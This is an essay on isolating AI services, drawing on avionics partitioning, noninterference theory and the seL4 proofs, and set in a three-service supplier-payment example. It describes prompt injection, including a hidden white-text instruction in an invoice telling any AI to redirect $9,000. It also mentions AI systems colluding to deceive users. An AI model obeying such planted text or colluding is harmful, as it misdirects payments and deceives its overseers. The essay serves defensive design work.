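# Resource isolation and semantic isolation between AI services

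## Aircraft partitions and AI services

Partitioning is a technique from aircraft electronics for running several programs on one computer so that a fault in one cannot damage the rest. Each partition, a program or group of programs, has its own protected memory, processor time and devices. A small trusted layer of software, the partitioning kernel, enforces the separation and carries messages between partitions. An operator can separate AI services in much the same way, by running each one in its own closed compartment. An AI service is an AI model with its instructions, memory and tools, set up to do a bounded task for users or other services.

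Aircraft partitions and AI services are harder to compare once they exchange messages. Programs on an aircraft mostly send each other numbers whose meaning their designers fixed in advance, such as an altitude or an oil temperature. AI services mostly send each other ordinary language, and a message can arrive intact through a permitted channel and still be wrong. Resource isolation guarantees that one component cannot affect another through shared memory, processor time, devices or undeclared channels, whereas semantic isolation would confine errors of meaning to the service where they arise. Aviation has long experience with resource isolation, but it is much less clear what could provide semantic isolation, or whether anything could.

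### From separate computers to a shared one

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each flight function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle (which manages engine thrust) and flight management. Engineers call this a federated architecture. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, says its great advantage is that it contains faults, because the functions share almost nothing through which a fault could spread. The functions exchange data, but a designer can build each one to detect and tolerate erratic data from the others.

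This arrangement requires a lot of hardware. A large transport aircraft of the late 1990s could carry as many as 50 processors across its major functions, and each processor took up space and needed power, cooling and maintenance. Even so, one faulty processor could prevent take-off, because a spare in one function could not replace a failed unit in another.

Separation also created safety problems. Thrust and pitch affect each other physically, but different computers controlled them. Rushby quotes an engineer who complained that the autothrottle constantly upset the autopilot's control of the flight path and vice versa, and that this was worst in turbulence. Designers added special modes to work around such conflicts, but the modes confused pilots, and Rushby connects that confusion with fatal crashes. Functions that need to cooperate can work less well when they are too strictly separated.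 The same concern applies to AI services, which people connect because they want them to work together.

The alternative is integrated modular avionics, in which several functions run on a common computer system with replicated hardware to survive breakdowns. This saves equipment and makes coordination easier, but it creates new paths for faults to spread. A faulty function might monopolise the processor or the communication lines, overwrite another function's memory, or send commands to equipment that another function controls. The affected function can do almost nothing about this by itself, because its defences would have to run on the machine that the fault has corrupted.

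Rushby's example is the Soviet spacecraft Phobos 1. By his account, it was lost after a keyboard buffer (a small area of memory for incoming keystrokes) overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. He mentions the episode only in a parenthesis, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration of the fault than as a settled history of the mission. On a shared computer without protection, a stray write was enough to cause the damage, even though the keyboard software sent flight control no message. Partitioning would have stopped the write at the boundary. A program that overflows in this way may keep working normally, so tests of that program alone can miss the damage it does elsewhere.

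Certification is another reason to partition. Under DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software when Rushby wrote, software needed the most demanding assurance, Level A, if its malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe. Without partitioning, an optional pilot information display that shares a processor with the autopilot would also need Level A, because a bug in the display could make the autopilot fail. With partitioning, each program needs only the level of assurance required for its own function, so engineers can spend their effort on the autopilot.

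### How a kernel keeps partitions apart

Partitioning is meant, roughly, to prevent sharing a computer from adding hazards that separate computers would not have. A broken processor would stop a function even on its own computer, so replication is used to protect against that. The kernel has to control memory, time, devices and messages.

Memory protection usually relies on hardware called the memory management unit. The processor has at least two modes, and ordinary programs run in user mode, in which the unit checks or translates every memory address against a set of tables that only the kernel can change. The kernel sets up these tables so that different partitions' memory areas do not overlap, except for any locations reserved for messages. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel saves the outgoing program's working values and restores those of the incoming one, which resumes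 where it left off. Software can provide similar protection without the hardware. A tool inspects a program's machine code and inserts a check before any memory access that it cannot show to be safe in advance. Rushby cites a version whose checks added only 4% to running time.

Aircraft partitions mainly need protection from each other's writes. Blasum points out in *Partitioning in Safety and Security* that ARINC 653, an industry standard for partitioned avionics, requires at minimum that partitions be prevented from writing outside their own areas, but does not require blocking reads. Since the check is already in place, blocking reads as well is a simple change, and Blasum treats it as the step from safety into security. AI services need this step because one service may hold a password that another must never see.

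Time protection usually means a fixed, repeating schedule. A partition might get 20 milliseconds in every 100, which it can divide among its own tasks. The kernel sets a timer when it hands over the processor and takes the processor back if the partition is still running when the timer runs out, so a program stuck in an endless loop wastes only its own partition's time. Blasum adds that the kernel must also ration memory, including the memory it uses to keep track of programs, or one partition could use up the supply by launching copies of itself.

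Taking back the processor does not help, however, if the stuck program was in the middle of using a device that the others need. The kernel could seize the device, but might find it in an inconsistent state. Rushby concludes that partitions should not share such devices directly. On most modern processors, a program operates a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so memory protection can reserve a device for one partition. If several partitions need the same device, a management partition owns it and mediates their requests. Devices that bypass the memory management unit when they write to memory need a separate hardware limit on the addresses they can reach.

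The Clementine spacecraft shows why a manager may have to check requests before passing them along. According to Rushby, a software fault sent garbage over a shared line. Nothing checked it before it reached an attached device, which interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

The kernel can pass messages between partitions by copying data from a buffer in the sender's memory to one in the receiver's, or by setting up a shared buffer that the sender writes and the receiver reads. Each pair of partitions needs its own buffer, since otherwise A could overwrite what B had sent to C. A partition should be able to send only where the system's configuration authorises it. Rushby prefers to have a program address a port named after a type of data ("air-data-sample", for instance) and let the configuration connect that port to a recipient. ARINC 653 uses ports of this general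 kind. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, while a queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver takes them. The system's integrators declare the ports and the channels between them beforehand, and a program cannot send a message along an undeclared channel.

Even numbers need some interpretation. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender labels each sensor reading with the time it expires, instead of the time it was measured. Suppose engine oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, the sensor is exact, and the receiver needs a value accurate to 0.5%. Each reading then expires after half a second. With the expiry time attached, only the partition that owns the sensor needs information about how quickly oil temperature changes. This works because an engineer can specify exactly what an oil temperature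 means and how quickly it goes out of date, whereas very few sentences in an email come with such a specification.

### What an AI service is

An AI service is built around a model, today usually a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and generates more text in response. The operator's instructions describe the task. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, and it holds the instructions, the messages received so far and the results of earlier steps. Memory here means stored notes or records that the surrounding software can copy back into the context window later. These notes are only some of the data held in hardware memory, which is the kind of memory a kernel protects. Tools are ordinary programs that let the service do things such as search a database or make a bank transfer. To use one, the model produces text in an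 agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the request, runs the tool and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there.

The operator's instructions and a stranger's email are text in the same context window, and the model has to infer from that text how to treat each. Sometimes it gets this wrong and follows an instruction that arrived as data, a failure known as prompt injection.

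The broader idea that advanced AI might consist of services comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general capability could belong to a large collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, with each doing a bounded task for a person or another program. Much earlier writing had pictured a single, self-improving agent with its own goals. Drexler's favourite example is a translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry but do nothing except turn one text into another.

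Drexler thinks such a structure would be easier to control, for reasons similar to Rushby's. Developers may not understand how a neural network works inside, but they decide what information it receives, how much computing power it has, which channels it can use and what it retains between tasks. These limits carry over from one component to the next, because "a component cannot transfer information that it does not have", however the components encode their communications. He suggests giving services only the information relevant to their task, running fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, and having diverse services criticise each other's answers. These measures are meant to prevent collusion, in which several AI systems cooperate to deceive the people who use them. He mentions fault isolation only in passing, as one benefit of building systems from modules.

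The controls Drexler describes fall short of a partitioning kernel. Developers can choose whether to shape and monitor the flow of information, whereas an aircraft's kernel imposes its limits on every program, regardless of how well the program is designed. Drexler also says that listing possible controls does not show that any of them is sufficient. His strongest argument is that a service cannot reveal information it lacks, but this does not prevent a service from making errors in the information it is supposed to pass on.

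Developers have also moved away from the specialised systems that Drexler mostly had in mind. Many services now run on the same general-purpose model with different instructions, so two services may be more alike than their separate compartments suggest.

### A reader, a planner and a payer

Consider a company that uses three AI services to pay its suppliers.

- The reader receives suppliers' emails and extracts the facts: who is asking for money, how much, for what, by when, and into which account.
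- The planner receives the reader's reports, compares them with the company's records and decides what to do. It may order a payment, wait, or refer the matter to an employee.
- The payer receives the planner's orders and sends the money. It alone holds the credentials for the company's bank account.

Each service runs in its own sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, network connections and computing resources a program can use. The company has declared one channel from the reader to the planner and another from the planner to the payer, but none from the reader to the payer. This design is sensible on Rushby's principles because the reader handles text from strangers, the payer can do the most harm, and the company wants to examine the payer closely without having to trust the reader as much.

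If the sandboxes work perfectly, a buffer overflow in the reader's software cannot access the payer's memory. If a huge attachment sends the reader into an endless loop, the reader uses up only its own share of computing time and the payer keeps running. The reader also cannot contact the bank, because it has neither the credentials nor a connection.

But suppose the reader receives an invoice for $4,800 and reports it as $48,000. The report arrives on time, in the right format, and through the channel the company declared for this purpose. If the planner accepts the figure, it orders a payment of $48,000 and the payer sends it, even though every sandbox has worked correctly. The company cannot close the channel, because the planner and the payer would then have nothing to act on. The remaining question is which of the reader's failures can still reach the payer when the boundaries are intact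 and the channels are open.

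## What resource isolation guarantees and what it leaves to the receiver

What an intact boundary guarantees determines which of the reader's failures can still affect the payer. Engineers have tried several times to state that guarantee exactly, and the hard part has usually been the messages that partitions are supposed to exchange.

### Two Gold Standards

In his 1999 report, Rushby proposes two benchmarks for partitioning and calls each a "Gold Standard". Under the first, a shared computer divided into partitions should contain faults just as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices and messages between partitions travel on dedicated lines. Designers can keep it in mind, but a programmer writing software for one partition cannot run tests on the ideal system.

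Engineers at the avionics company Collins suggested the second benchmark to him. It requires the behaviour and performance of software in one partition to be "unaffected by the software in other partitions". Programmers can use this version because, under it, a program runs the same way whether the other partitions are empty or full. Its developers can test and certify it on the real machine with the other partitions empty, and their results still hold when those partitions contain real and possibly faulty programs.

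The flaw is that the other partitions usually can't be empty. Most programs need something to supply their inputs and accept their outputs, so developers have to put stand-ins in those partitions. An autopilot that receives altitude readings from another partition is affected by that partition, as its designers intend. Rushby concludes that "unaffected" must be qualified to allow intended communication and nothing else, but he leaves the qualification for later work. For partitions that never communicate, the two standards are almost equivalent.

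*Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby's slides for a discussion session, presents two definitions from certification authorities. Component X is strictly protected from component Y if nothing Y does affects X's operation, and safely protected if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties. X loses strict protection as soon as it acts on anything Y sends. It can still be safely protected, but that depends on what X does with the message, which a kernel does not control.

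### Noninterference

Computer security researchers had already worked on the same problem because they wanted to show that secret information could not influence what an ordinary user sees. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition called noninterference, which says that one component does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can change what the second later observes.

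Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, models the computer as a machine that performs one action at a time. Each action belongs to some component, changes the machine's state and returns an output. A policy lists which components may influence which others. The system is secure if, for every sequence of actions α and every further action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

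Here s₀ is the starting state, run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after performing α, and dom(a) is the component that performs a. The purge function deletes from α every action by a component that the policy bars from influencing dom(a). The test is to run the machine again without those actions and compare the outputs.

Suppose the policy bars A from influencing B, and the machine performs two of A's actions, then one of B's, then another of A's. The purged sequence contains only B's action. If any experiment B can run gives a different result after the full sequence than after the purged one, then something A did has affected B.

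Resource isolation covers more than stray writes to memory. In his 1999 report, Rushby describes a file system in which no two users may have files with the same name. If user B tries to create a file and gets an error, B learns that the name is taken. User A can therefore signal to B by creating files with prearranged names, without writing to any location that B can read. This matters to an aircraft engineer even if nobody wants to send secret signals, because a fault in A could use up a name that B needs.

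Nobody can test every possible sequence of actions, so engineers check conditions on single steps instead. An unwinding theorem shows that three such conditions are enough to cover every sequence. First, if two states look the same to B, any action by B must return the same output in both. Second, two such states must still look the same to B after any one action is performed in both. Third, an action by a component that may not influence B must leave B's view of the state unchanged.

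### The encryption controller

Plain noninterference works for policies that bar or permit influence outright. Some designs permit influence only along a particular route. Rushby's main example is a controller that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. It has four parts:

- RED receives the unencrypted messages and splits each one into a body and a header.
- CRYPTO encrypts the body.
- BYPASS carries the header, which has to stay readable because the network's switches use it to direct the message.
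- BLACK joins the header to the encrypted body and sends the result onto the network.

RED may influence CRYPTO and BYPASS, and both may influence BLACK, but RED may not influence BLACK directly. Rushby calls such a policy intransitive, because permission for each step does not give RED permission to influence BLACK directly.

The original formula gives the wrong answer for this design. The policy bars RED from influencing BLACK directly, so the purge deletes all of RED's actions. BLACK then has no messages to assemble, so its output changes and a good controller fails the test.

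Haigh and Young repaired the definition by changing what the purge deletes. An action by RED now stays in the sequence if CRYPTO or BYPASS acts after it, because either could legitimately have carried its effects to BLACK. The purge deletes RED's other actions. If RED has a hidden path straight to BLACK, deleting them will change BLACK's output and expose the path. Getting this right was surprisingly difficult. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at intransitive policies was incorrect, and Rushby argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also incorrect, so he used a proof-checking program to verify his own.

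The repaired definition still restricts only the route information takes. Rushby mentions in a footnote that specifying what CRYPTO and BYPASS must do is a separate problem. Suppose RED mistakenly puts a secret body where the header should go. BYPASS passes it to BLACK, which sends it onto the network unencrypted. The policy still holds, because the information took a permitted route. To prevent this, BYPASS would have to recognise a proper header.

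### One number, right or wrong

Each condition is easier to check in a smaller case. Partition A measures the fuel in a tank, and partition B uses the figure to decide whether the aircraft can reach its destination. A third component, C, represents the declared buffer and copies one number from A's memory to a place where B can read it. A may influence C and C may influence B, but A may not influence B directly.

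The tank holds 250 kilograms. A should send 250, but a bug sometimes swaps the first two digits and A sends 520. The last column of the table shows a different fault, in which A writes 520 directly into B's private memory.

| Condition | A sends 250 | A sends 520 | A writes 520 into B's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial partitioning | holds | holds | fails |
| Temporal partitioning | holds | holds | holds |
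| First Gold Standard | holds | holds | fails |
| Intransitive noninterference, with C in between | holds | holds | fails |
| Second Gold Standard unqualified, or plain noninterference | fails | fails | fails |

Rushby calls the protection of memory and private devices spatial partitioning. Sending either number through the buffer doesn't violate it, because A changes nothing that belongs to B. He calls the protection of processor time and other shared services temporal partitioning. Sending either number doesn't violate this either, because copying 520 takes no longer than copying 250.

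If A had run on its own computer, the same fault would still have made it send 520 down its dedicated line. Sharing a computer has therefore added no hazard under the first Gold Standard.

Intransitive noninterference holds for the faulty sequence, in which A sets its outgoing number to 520 and C then copies it. C acts after A and may influence B, so the purge deletes nothing. Both sides of the equation then describe the same run, so it holds whatever the number is. If A instead writes directly into B's memory and C does not act afterwards, the purge deletes the write, B's output changes, and the equation fails.

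The unqualified standards in the last row reject 250 as well as 520. They forbid all influence, and B behaves differently when it has a fuel figure than when its buffer is empty.

So every condition gives the same result for 250 as for 520. A better purge function wouldn't change this, because 520 is wrong in that it doesn't match the fuel in the tank, and the model includes only the computer's states, actions and outputs. An engineer could add the tank to the model and require A's number to match it, but that would be a specification of A's job, and every other program on the aircraft would need a different one. A kernel is useful largely because it can enforce the same separation without any of these specifications.

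Rushby similarly complains that noninterference can record that A influences B, but does not distinguish legitimate influence, through the known stream of messages, from illegitimate influence, such as a change to B's private data. Intransitive policies partly restore that distinction, but they require an added component like C, which he finds artificial. They distinguish influence only by its route, so 520 counts as legitimate because it takes the same legitimate route as 250.

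Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, also considers plain noninterference too strong for aircraft, where partitions communicate both directly and through shared equipment. He warns that exemptions written into the definition might cover too much of the system's behaviour. He therefore formalises the comparison with separate computers, requiring that the shared system produce no result that an equivalent set of separate computers could not. This forbids only computations whose results depend on improper sharing, not the sharing itself. His model covers memory but not timing. Like the first Gold Standard, it allows 520 because separate computers could also produce that result.

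### Trusting the receiver

People who partition for safety and people who partition for security disagree about how much to trust the receiver. Rushby illustrates this with two programs, A and B, that take turns on a processor and share a piece of memory he calls a scratchpad. Each program restarts from a known point at every turn and uses the scratchpad for temporary data. Their developers have verified that each program works correctly whatever the scratchpad contains when its turn starts.

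If safety is the only concern, A and B can share the scratchpad even if the designers want them isolated, because B overwrites or ignores any rubbish a faulty A may leave there. Sharing is still a security leak, because B could read what A left behind. The safety engineer accepts that a working B won't read the leftover data, but the security engineer assumes nothing about B, even when it is working, and so has to clear the memory or keep it separate.

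The safety argument depends on B starting afresh rather than resuming where it left off. If B resumed, A could run in the middle of B's calculation and change values that B was still using. B's developers never verified B against such changes.

Security is not always the stricter of the two, though. One program can signal to another by varying when things happen, for example by giving up the processor early. Security engineers often tolerate such a timing channel after adding randomness to slow it, typically to less than ten bits per second. In an aircraft, the added randomness would make matters worse, because one program could still disturb another's timing, which would also become less predictable.

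An operator of AI services needs the security engineer's protection against leaks but, like the safety engineer, also depends on the receiver. The scratchpad is harmless because B's developers verified that its old contents don't matter. The operator has no comparable proof that a sentence in a language model's context window won't affect its output, and the planner has to use the reader's report to do its job.

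### What the receiver still has to prove

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) addresses the receiver's side of the problem. Authorities certify an aircraft as a whole, and Rushby asks whether engineers could certify some software components separately and combine the results. The general answer is discouraging, because the effects of failures are not confined to the interfaces that designers specify. Concorde's tyres normally interacted with the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight and giving off heat. A disintegrating tyre could also penetrate the fuel tanks in the wings, an interaction that no description of the normal interface would have included.

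When partitioning works, a faulty software component can affect a working one only by supplying faulty data or by performing its own function incorrectly. It cannot, for example, overwrite the working component's memory or take its processor time. An engineer can then reason about each component from stated assumptions about the others, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning.

For example, the engineers of a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, assume that the engine controller behaves in a certain way and prove that, if it does, the reverser works. The controller's engineers make assumptions about the reverser and prove that the controller works if those hold. Each team must also prove that its component behaves as the other team assumed. This argument is circular and can go wrong, so it needs a carefully chosen rule of inference. Rushby points to a rule by McMillan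 and has verified its soundness with a proof tool.

This would be enough to show that the system works when nothing fails. Certifiers also want to know what happens when something fails, so Rushby separates normal assumptions from abnormal ones, which describe how a neighbour may behave after a fault. The reverser might normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but it should check that the data are intact and recent, and do something safe if they are not. Its engineers have to show that the reverser does its job safely under every combination of faults they have assumed possible, which Rushby calls safe function. They also have to show that it still delivers one of the guarantees that others rely on.

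To prevent a domino effect, Rushby also requires that faults not get worse as they pass from one component to the next. He assigns normal guarantees to level 0 and weaker ones to higher levels, and grades a component's internal faults on the same scale. If a component's own faults are at level 2 and all its neighbours deliver guarantees at level 2 or better, the component must itself deliver level 2 or better.

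This gives B's engineers a definite list of things to prove about the fuel figure. Rushby had already insisted in the 1999 report that a receiver must allow for arbitrary data anywhere in a buffer it shares with the sender. B therefore has to act safely if the number is missing, out of date, or larger than the tank could hold. If the tank holds 600 kilograms, 520 passes all these checks. B could also estimate the remaining fuel from an earlier reading and the rate at which the engines burn it. If the estimate is about 255, B can reject 520. But this works only because B has a second source of information and a physical law connecting it to the first.

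Without a second source, B's engineers have two options, and the kernel doesn't help with either. They can design B to act safely even when the figure is plausible but false, perhaps by always planning for a large reserve. Or they can assume that A never sends a plausible false figure, in which case A's engineers have to prove it.

The planner is in a harder position than B because its abnormal inputs include any text the reader might produce. Rushby allows for cases this severe in *Modular Certification*, where he says engineers can show that some components are safe with no assumptions about their neighbours, even if those neighbours appear actively malicious. A planner that referred every payment to an employee would come close to meeting this standard, but the company would gain little from it. To get a more useful planner, the company would have to state which kinds of bad report it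 expects and prove that the planner handles them. A missing report or a malformed amount is easy to define, but it is much less clear how to define a false sentence that reads exactly like a true one.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

All of this assumes that the kernel enforces its boundaries, and there is unusually strong evidence that one kernel, seL4, does. seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that provides basic mechanisms and leaves most other operating-system services to ordinary programs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof, in *seL4*, that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a variant of intransitive noninterference. As far as they knew, this was the first such proof completed for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel.

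The proof assumes that every program that runs after start-up is malicious and that these programs can conspire. They know the code and configuration of the whole system and lack only the private contents of other partitions. They can run any instructions and make any request to the kernel. Under these assumptions, they cannot learn anything the policy forbids through the kernel's stored data.

Murray and colleagues built on two earlier results. One, which took about 25 person-years, showed that the C code behaves as a simpler abstract specification requires. The other showed, roughly, that the system's state changes only in ways that the running program's permissions authorise. The team could then prove noninterference for the abstract specification and carry the result over to the C code, which they estimate saved about nine-tenths of the effort. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe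 further work on seL4, including a proof that the compiled binary matches the C code and an analysis of the kernel's worst-case execution time.

The proof also restricts how partitions may communicate. One partition can write to a page of memory that another may only read, or send the other partition a notification without waiting for a reply. The theorem implies that the receiver cannot use the kernel's stored data to send anything back. Murray and colleagues had to forbid the kernel's synchronous messages between partitions, in which the sender waits for the receiver, because the sender learns something about the receiver from the wait.

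In 2013 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. The project's current list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, no longer includes the compiler on architectures where an automatic tool checks its output. The proofs still assume that about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that no device writes to memory directly unless someone has verified its driver. This condition is awkward for AI services because the graphics processors that usually run large models write to memory directly.

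Timing is the largest gap. The proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model captures every channel through which information could leak, but the seL4 project says the model does not. *Time Protection* (2018) distinguishes storage channels, which a kernel can in principle eliminate completely and which the seL4 proof covers, from timing channels, which require the two parties to have a common notion of time. Murray and colleagues found a timing channel in their own scheduler, where a partition could overrun its time slot by making a request to the kernel just before the slot ended.

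Better proofs could close some of these gaps. If the company ran its three AI services as partitions on a fully verified kernel, with a shared page that the reader can write and the planner can only read, it could rule out two failures. The planner couldn't leak payment records back to the reader through the kernel, and the reader couldn't write to the payer's memory. But the reader could still write any amount on the shared page, whether $4,800 or $48,000.

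## Semantic errors and four meanings of semantic isolation

The $48,000 report is a semantic error because the message arrived correctly but its content was wrong. To call the content wrong, we need something to compare it with, and the right comparison isn't obvious. Three older distinctions help us choose, two from the engineering of reliable computers and one from the theory of communication.

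### Content, timing and the message that escapes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies the ways a computer system can fail its users, who may be people or other programs. In a content failure, the system delivers the wrong information. In a timing failure, the information arrives too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. If both content and timing are wrong, the system has either halted or begun producing erratic output, sometimes called babbling. The reader's report arrived on time, so it is purely a content failure.

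Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the specification was faulty. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure. This makes the definition hard to turn into a mechanical test, but it suits tasks done in ordinary language, because nobody can write down everything a good summary has to contain.

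They also distinguish failures from errors. An error is a part of the system's state that could lead to a failure. Many errors never do, because a backup compensates for them or new data overwrite them. When the reader delivers the figure $48,000, it has failed. For the three services as a whole, the figure is only an error until the payer sends the money, so the system's failure can still be prevented before then.

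Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, explains why partitioning alone is not enough to stop a semantic error. He divides a system into fault-containment regions, each a set of parts that one fault could affect together because they share something such as a power supply or a clock. Engineers assume that different regions fail independently, but that assumption may not hold if the isolation between regions is missing or if a faulty region sends an erroneous message to a healthy one. A partitioning kernel supplies the isolation, but erroneous messages need an error detector. Kopetz requires the detector to be in a different region from the unit it checks, so asking the reader to check its own report would not meet this requirement.

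His slides also give some measurements of how well detectors work. Experimenters injected faults into components and counted how often a faulty component went silent, which is the safer way to fail. With no detector, it went silent about 50 times for every worse failure. A guardian (a separate unit that can cut off transmission) beside the component raised the ratio to about 1,000 to one. With an independent guardian at the centre of the network, the experimenters had seen none of the worse failures.

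These figures cover only timing errors. Each component in Kopetz's design sends in a fixed time slot, so a guardian with the timetable can recognise a badly timed message without reading its contents. There is no such timetable for the values inside the messages.

### Weaver's three levels

The mathematician Warren Weaver approached the subject from the side of communication. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explained the work of Claude Shannon, who had founded the mathematical theory a year earlier, and placed it among three levels of problem:

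- The technical problem is how accurately the symbols travel.
- The semantic problem is how closely the receiver's interpretation matches the meaning the sender intended.
- The effectiveness problem is whether the message leads the receiver to act as the sender wanted.

Shannon's theory applies directly to the technical problem. If the sender does not exceed the channel's capacity, a suitable code can make transmission errors as rare as desired. But the theory does not deal with meaning, so even a perfect code would only ensure that "$48,000" arrives as sent. Weaver compares the theory to a discreet telegraph clerk who accepts every message without caring whether the news is sad or happy.

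By Weaver's tests, the $48,000 report is successful communication at all three levels, including the semantic one. The planner takes the report to mean exactly what the reader put in it, and then orders the payment the report calls for. A fraudster's email also passes these tests if the victim understands it and pays. Weaver compares the receiver's interpretation with the sender's intention, and he has no separate test for whether the message is true.

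A definition of semantic error therefore needs two parts. Suppose the intended receiver gets a message intact, on time and through a permitted channel. There is a semantic error if either:

- the message does not say what the sender's function required it to say (a content error), or
- the receiver takes it to mean something other than what it says (a misreading).

A message's meaning depends on the conventions the two sides share, such as units and formats. Where no convention applies, it depends on how a competent reader of the language would understand the message. Prompt injection is a misreading under this definition, because the model treats a stranger's words as an instruction it should follow.

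### Hard cases

In September 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a data file. Ground software calculated the push from each small thruster firing and wrote the results to the file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path. The interface documents required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. If a firing delivered 10 pound-seconds, the file gave the number 10, and the navigators took this as 10 newton-seconds when the true figure was 44.5 newton-seconds.

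Each mistake was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because the spacecraft's lopsided solar array caught the sunlight unevenly. The navigators planned for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. Engineers later estimated it at 57 kilometres, and NASA considered anything below 80 unsurvivable.

This was a content error. The documents specified a unit for every number in the file, and by that convention the number meant 10 newton-seconds. That was false, although the number was correct in pound-seconds. The navigators read it as they were supposed to. Without the documents, the two teams would only have had different habits, and there would have been no fact about which side was wrong.

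The navigators also had a second source of information, like the one that let partition B catch a plausible false figure in the fuel example. Estimates based only on the Doppler shift of the spacecraft's radio signal consistently put its path closer to the planet. People noticed the disagreement and reported it informally, but nobody resolved it, so the second source did not help. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) blamed the failure to resolve it partly on the team's incomplete understanding of the spacecraft and partly on poor communication within the project.

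The Clementine spacecraft is a less clear case. A device on it mistook garbage from a faulty program for a thruster command. Both delivery and meaning went wrong, but the definition doesn't count this as a semantic error because the garbage should never have reached the device. The remedy depends on whether the faulty program was ever supposed to command that device, which Rushby doesn't say. If it wasn't, a kernel could have blocked the message without interpreting it. If it was, the garbage would have come through a permitted channel, and only a checker that could detect an absurd thruster command would have helped.

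A summary can be true and still misleading. Suppose a supplier writes that $4,800 is due on Friday, less $1,000 if the company returns the old pump. The reader reports the supplier's name, the amount of $4,800, the work, the date and the account, but not the discount. Every item is true, and the reader has met its specification because it extracted everything the company told it to. But its function is to give the planner the information it needs about the bill, and by that standard it has made a content error. Someone at the company could reasonably object that the reader was never asked about discounts. Avižienis and colleagues expect this kind of dispute.

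The opposite case is a correct message that the receiver misreads. If the company always writes the day before the month, a report that payment is due on "03/04" means 3 April. A planner that takes it as 4 March pays a month early. The reader's report is correct, so even a perfect check of it would find no error.

Asking the planner whether it has understood doesn't show whether it has, either. Weaver points out that a listener who answers "Certainly, I do" may have misunderstood the question. He thinks explanations can make the difficulty tolerable but never eliminate it. The planner could still write the date back in words, which would expose this particular mistake.

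Sometimes two receivers disagree and neither is faulty. Kopetz describes a brake command whose signal is slightly outside its specification. The two left brakes accept it, the two right brakes reject it, and the car turns. Every brake works correctly, because each accepts all signals within the specification, and the specification doesn't define how to treat signals just outside it. Ordinary language often leaves room for the same kind of disagreement. One service could read "the work will finish soon" as days and another as weeks, and neither would have broken a rule.

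### Four definitions and four emails

Semantic isolation was introduced as confinement of semantic errors to the service where they arise. That could mean at least four different things:

- (a) No influence: no message affects the receiver at all.
- (b) Correct content: only messages whose content is correct cross the boundary.
- (c) Bounded influence: a message can change only named parts of the receiver's behaviour, within a stated range.
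- (d) Robust receiver: the receiver meets its own specification whatever permitted message arrives.

To compare them, suppose the company has hired a firm to repair its boiler. The order allows $120 an hour, up to $5,000 in total, and the company has the firm's bank account on file. The company also owes some painters a $2,000 advance on Friday. The boiler firm might send any of four emails.

1. The misread amount. The firm sends an invoice for $4,800, and the reader reports $48,000.
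2. The hidden instruction. An intruder has added text to the firm's invoice, in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI system to send $9,000 to a new account and to hold all other payments. The reader copies the text into its report.
3. The misleading truth. The firm writes: "We finished on Tuesday. Forty hours at $120 comes to $4,800." Both sentences are true, but the firm worked only thirty hours. The reader reports both sentences accurately.
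4. The bad news. The firm has found a crack in the boiler. The repair will cost $9,000, and the heating will stay off for another two weeks. All of this is true. The planner should ask an employee to approve the extra cost, and should hold the painters' advance, because the paint needs a warm building to dry.

#### No influence

This is plain noninterference between the reader and the planner. It makes the first three emails harmless, and the enforcer only has to know which service is sending to which. It also makes the bad news useless. Weaver observes that communication either affects what the receiver does, in a broad sense of doing, or has no discernible effect. If the reader cannot influence the planner, the company has no reason to run the reader. The definition suits the reader and the payer, which have no reason to communicate, but not services that are meant to cooperate.

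#### Correct content

Most people would probably first take semantic isolation to mean this. An enforcer with access to the original invoice would stop the $48,000 and let the bad news through.

The hidden instruction is harder to stop. If the reader obeyed it and reported that the firm had a new account, the report would be false and the enforcer would block it. But if the reader only copies the instruction, its report is true, because the email does contain those words. The instruction itself is an order, which is neither true nor false. The enforcer therefore lets the copy through, and the planner may then obey it.

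The misleading email also passes, because each sentence in it is true. We could define "correct" more broadly, so that a message must not leave the planner with a false belief. The enforcer would then need the number of hours the firm worked, and it would have to predict what the planner would conclude from the email. Even a strict version of this definition doesn't cover misreadings. The report containing "03/04" is correct, and the planner misreads it after it has crossed the boundary.

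Requiring correct content also blocks more useful communication than it appears to. Nobody at the company can tell from an email whether the boiler is cracked, so a strict enforcer would have to hold the email reporting the crack until someone had inspected the boiler. It would also have to hold every honest estimate. An enforcer that knew enough to check every report the reader receives, if one is possible, would leave the reader with little to do.

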